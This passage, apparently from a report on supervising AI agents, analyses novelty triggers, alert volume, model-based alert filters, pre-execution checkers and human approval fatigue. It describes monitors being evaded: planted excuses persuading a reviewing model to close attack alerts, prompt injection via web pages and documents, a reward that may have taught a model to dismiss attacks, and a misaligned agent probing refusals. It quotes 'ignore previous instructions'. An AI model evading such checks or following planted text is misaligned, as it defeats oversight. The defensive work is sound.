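Comparing an agent with its peers can separate honest change that affects the whole group, as December does with card customers' spending, from drift in a single agent. Suppose a company has 20 invoice agents that each read 1,000 records a day. If one starts reading 3% more each day while the others stay at 1,000, an alarm set 20% above the group's median goes off on day 7.

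Pooling the agents' data also limits how far any one of them can move the baseline. If 20 agents are equally busy, a single misbehaving agent supplies about 5% of the data, so Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of 0.05 radii would roughly apply if the others' behavior stayed stable. This protection disappears if all the agents share the same fault. It also requires enough agents in the same role, which a small company may not have.

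Updates complicate the comparison because if the company gives ten of the twenty agents a new model on Monday, each half may look abnormal compared with the other. The company could instead update one agent first and compare it with the other nineteen for a week. Reviewers would then see most of the new behavior in one agent before the other nineteen repeat it. However, the other agents would have to wait for the update, and a week's trial would miss rare tasks such as the annual email to the auditors.

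## What happens after the trigger: alert volume and the quality of review

Even with a clean and current baseline, a novelty trigger only sends an action to review. Its usefulness then depends on how many harmless actions it flags for each harmful one, and on whether the reviewer can tell them apart. These are the argument's second and fourth premises, and they are related because people who see almost nothing but false alarms tend to stop looking closely.

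### Two harmful actions in 100,000

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful, and the trigger flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 1.6 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1 alert in 626 is for a harmful action. At three minutes each, the alerts would take about 50 hours to review, which is a full day's work for more than six people.

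A more sensitive trigger would barely help. Even if it flagged every harmful action, only 1 alert in 501 would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise that to about 1 in 63, so the engineer gains far more from a feature that is rarely new in harmless work.

As agents become safer, a smaller share of alerts will be real. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, describes an outside test in which planted instructions succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average against Anthropic's newest models, even with permission checks switched off. If better models cut harmful actions from 2 a day to 2 every ten days, the trigger would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1 alert in 6,250 would be real.

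The company can add a second filter, such as a language model that reads each alert and closes those it classifies as harmless. Suppose this filter removes 90% of the false alarms and 35% of the true ones. About 101 alerts a day remain, of which 1 in 97 is real, and one person can review them in five hours. But the share of harmful actions that reach a human reviewer falls from 80% to 52%.

### What can happen to a flagged action

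| Response | When it acts | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | After the action, if anyone reads the log | Almost nothing |
| A second look by a model | Before or after the action, depending on the design | Usually less than a cent, and a few seconds if the action waits |
| A pause for human approval | Before the action | A few minutes of somebody's time, while the agent waits |
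| Temporary loss of access | After the flagged action, but before later ones | The agent's work stops until staff restore it |

If the invoice agent tries to email the supplier list to a stranger, only a check that holds the email can prevent the leak. A log helps investigators afterwards, but only if someone kept one. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did.

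Temporarily cutting off an agent's access limits the damage from an attack that takes several steps. AWS recommends that the software first save a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations, then attach a rule to the agent's account that denies every request, and tell dependent systems to switch to a fallback. Stopping the program isn't enough, because somebody could restart it with the same permissions. AWS also advises that more than one person approve the agent's return.

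Suspending an agent is too drastic a response to a first-seen event alone, since it would cause about 1,000 needless suspensions a day. Even with better evidence, it involves a trade-off between speed, reviewer workload and the number of attacks contained. When Canale let a language model's verdicts cut off access automatically in the simulated company, the system contained 17 attacks, after a median of 8.9 minutes. It took 16 automatic actions a day, two of them against harmless activity that resembled an attack. With a person reviewing every alert, it contained 32 attacks, but the median time rose to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews rose from 6 to 76 a day.

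### Google's layers of review after the fact

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection reviews what agents have already done. It was in private preview in September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Fast statistical and small machine-learning models first scan all of an agent's sessions for outliers. A language model then classifies the flagged sessions as threats or not and gives a reason. Using the more expensive language model only on flagged sessions saves money. The third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

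The first layer looks for outliers in general, and a first-seen event is only one kind of outlier. Pogorelec gives an example in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same listing tool repeatedly until it has fetched the whole catalog. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, and a first-seen rule for tools and destinations wouldn't fire because the agent uses a familiar tool on a familiar database. However, a statistical pass could miss a single email to a new domain.

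The system works from logs, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't stop the call it flags. Google Cloud describes the analysis as near real-time, which might be fast enough to interrupt a long attack. The documentation gives no recall or false-positive rate, so customers can't tell from it how many real threats the first layer fails to flag or the language model dismisses.

### What a language model removes from the queue

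Canale measured that kind of loss. A language model received the alerts from the system that combined and discounted signals, with up to 25 of the events behind each alert, and could close the alerts it judged harmless. False positives fell by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about 3. But of the 39 attacks the system had detected, Gemini 4 left 12 (31%) without any alert, and a smaller Gemini model left 17 (44%).

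A fixed policy reduced the loss by letting the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the system's own risk score was below 0.9. The smaller model then lost 11 attacks instead of 17, but there were 4.6 more false positives a day.

Canale's final system limited the model further. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more went straight to people, and the model judged only the rest. Over three simulated periods of two days each, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached people regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and dismissed none of the other 25 attacks. In three new periods it dismissed 4 of 23, so the earlier result was partly luck. The arrangement worked mainly because the model could dismiss so few of the detected attacks.

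A yes-or-no novelty trigger produces no risk score, so it can't be used to choose which alerts should bypass the model. The engineer has to rank the alerts by something else, such as the harm each action could do.

Rare attacks cause another problem if the company trains its own model for this job. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and 0 if it wasn't. For an alert that has probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are

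closing: 1 − 2p
sending to a person: 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore earns a higher expected reward than sending it to a person whenever p is below 0.4. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it hadn't seen. After it, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% in six separate runs. Canale suspects the reward caused the increase but couldn't test this directly. The simulation also contained about 49 attacks a day for 200 employees, far more than a real company would face. Where only 1 alert in 626 is real, the penalty for closing an attack would have to be about 625 instead of 1 before sending an average alert to a person earned the higher expected reward.

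An attacker can also persuade the model to close an alert. In Canale's tests, planted commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible excuses worked, such as a note that the operations team had authorized a program for an urgent fix. An attacker who saw only the verdicts and had up to eight attempts persuaded the smaller model to close 56% of the attacks it hadn't already closed. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and no more after three further attempts. With the fixed policy, the figures fell to 30% for the smaller model and 8% for Gemini 4.

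A hijacked agent may repeat an attacker's excuse in good faith, for example in an email that the model reviewing the alert would read.

### Models that judge a call before it runs

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic tries to prevent this. A model checks tool calls before they run, using the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations or anything its tools returned. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the checking model doesn't receive the page. It receives only the call that would send the passwords and the user's messages, which never mentioned that address.

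The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model reasons through the same information before deciding.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and only about 11% of the correct alarms about real overreach, a much better trade-off than Canale's model achieved. A filter this good would change the earlier example's 1 in 626 to about 1 in 34. However, the middle column covers only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. The filter was also correcting another model's alarms, and novelty alarms may be harder to sort.

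In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history.

When the model blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so most false alarms lead to one retry and no human review. This works well when the agent made an honest mistake, but a misaligned agent could use the refusals to learn what the check lets through.

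Google has a separate product of this kind, semantic governance policies. A judge model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with a company's own plain-language rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). In one example, a finance agent reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete draft forecasts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. The verdicts can vary, so Google recommends a trial run in which the judge records its verdicts without blocking anything.

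Neither product's judge needs an action history. If a company can afford to have a model check every consequential call before it runs, using novelty to choose which calls the model checks saves a little computing but leaves familiar actions unchecked. Novelty would be more useful for telling the model that a recipient is new, or for helping decide when to interrupt a person.

### How often people approve requests

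People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. In their account of auto mode, Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If 2 in 100,000 actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer who looked only for harm would approve 99.998% of all actions.

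An experiment in the August article tests attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The checking model blocked 89% of the same commands.

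The testers also added very little to the model. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, though a company may put a human reviewer behind a model in the hope that each will catch what the other misses.

These results probably exaggerate how careless people are at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. A full-time alert reviewer should also do better than a programmer interrupted mid-task. But if the reviewers in the earlier example were no better than the testers, the company would catch only 7% of harmful actions, because the trigger flags 80%, the filter keeps 65% of those, and reviewers recognize 13.6% of what is left.

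Repetition made the testers worse at refusing dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer working through the filtered queue of 101 alerts would pass that point halfway through the day.

Surveys of working developers have found similar results. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest, at 36%, for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, which includes the invoice agent's email to a new domain. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve actions without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem with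 agents were less careful than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more, though the difference remained after adjusting for use.

Many users turn off permission prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off.

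Some of these users may instead be supervising by watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. A user who is watching can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but would be too late to stop it from sending an email.

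### Giving the reviewer something to judge

Fewer alerts won't be enough, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session. The content shown to the reviewer also matters. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those plans may be rejected over taste, but users evidently read them.

Many prompts give people little information to judge an action by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports to prompts that showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. In one case, the prompt was for permission to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but can contain any instructions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action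 without careful checking. The survey can't establish whether comparing versions made them more careful, because developers who were already careful may be more likely to compare versions.

A reviewer could act on an alert showing that the invoice agent has never written to this domain, that the attachment contains bank details for 140 suppliers, and that the address came from an invoice that arrived this morning.

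In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be undone. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. The warning also applies to any baseline that learns from approvals.

### Making only new and irreversible actions wait

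Robotics researchers had to ration human attention before AI agents were common. In 2021 Ryan Hoque and colleagues published ThriftyDAgger, a method that lets a robot hand control to a person when its state is unlike those it has learned from (novelty) or when it estimates that it will probably fail at the task (risk). The user sets a limit on how often the robot may hand over control, and the method adjusts its thresholds to fit. Fleet-DAgger, a 2022 follow-up, divides a few human supervisors' time among many robots.

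Developers of software agents have used risk more than novelty to decide which actions to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products in use reduced interruptions either by letting agents do more without asking or by relying on a correctly configured sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can do little damage. Screening actions by risk was the only approach with the potential for both few interruptions and high security, and the paper found it only in academic work. Anthropic's auto mode now comes close to this approach. It lets an agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check, and has the model check most other actions.

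A company could combine the two signals as follows.

| | Familiar to the agent | New to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Run and log | Run, log and have a model review it later |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Have a model check it first | Hold for a person |

ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation is novel or risky, while this gate sends an action to a person only when it is both new and irreversible. Requiring both can greatly reduce the number of reviews. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Suppose the same share applies to the company with 100,000 actions a day, and that harmless new actions are irreversible no more often than familiar ones. Reviewing every action that was either new or irreversible would then mean checking about 1,800 harmless ones a day, compared with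 at most 8 if an action had to be both.

If three quarters of the harmful actions that the trigger flags are irreversible, 1.2 harmful actions a day would be put on hold along with those 8, and about 1 in 8 of the actions on hold would be harmful. The other flagged harmful actions would run, and a model would review them afterwards.

The figure of 8 is probably too low, because an agent's new action is often contacting someone new, and nobody can unsend an email. If a tenth of the harmless new actions were irreversible, 100 of them would wait for review, and 1 in 84 of all held actions would be a real problem. The 0.8% is also an average across very different agents, and it relies on the judgments of an AI model that saw each call in isolation. The invoice agent sends about 20 irreversible confirmations a day. A rule based only on consequences would interrupt somebody for each one, whereas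 the combined rule would do so only when the agent writes to a new supplier.

Engineers can also make more actions reversible. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes software that saves the current state before an agent destroys or overwrites anything, so that the operator can restore it. Deletions could then run without waiting for review, and a person would need to review only actions that affect something outside the company's systems.

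A reviewer can know what an action will do without knowing whether the agent should take it. In Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some wrote rules in advance for actions that would spend money, send or publish information, delete something or read private data. Salerno and colleagues report that these rules blocked less overreach than either requiring approval for each action or letting a model decide. One likely reason is that the day's tasks required some spending, sending and deleting. Participants also explicitly approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

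The gate also works only as well as the features it relies on. In the bank-account fraud, no person sees the payment unless the trigger tracks account numbers. If it does, staff can still undo the change of account until the next payment run, so a review the following morning would be soon enough.
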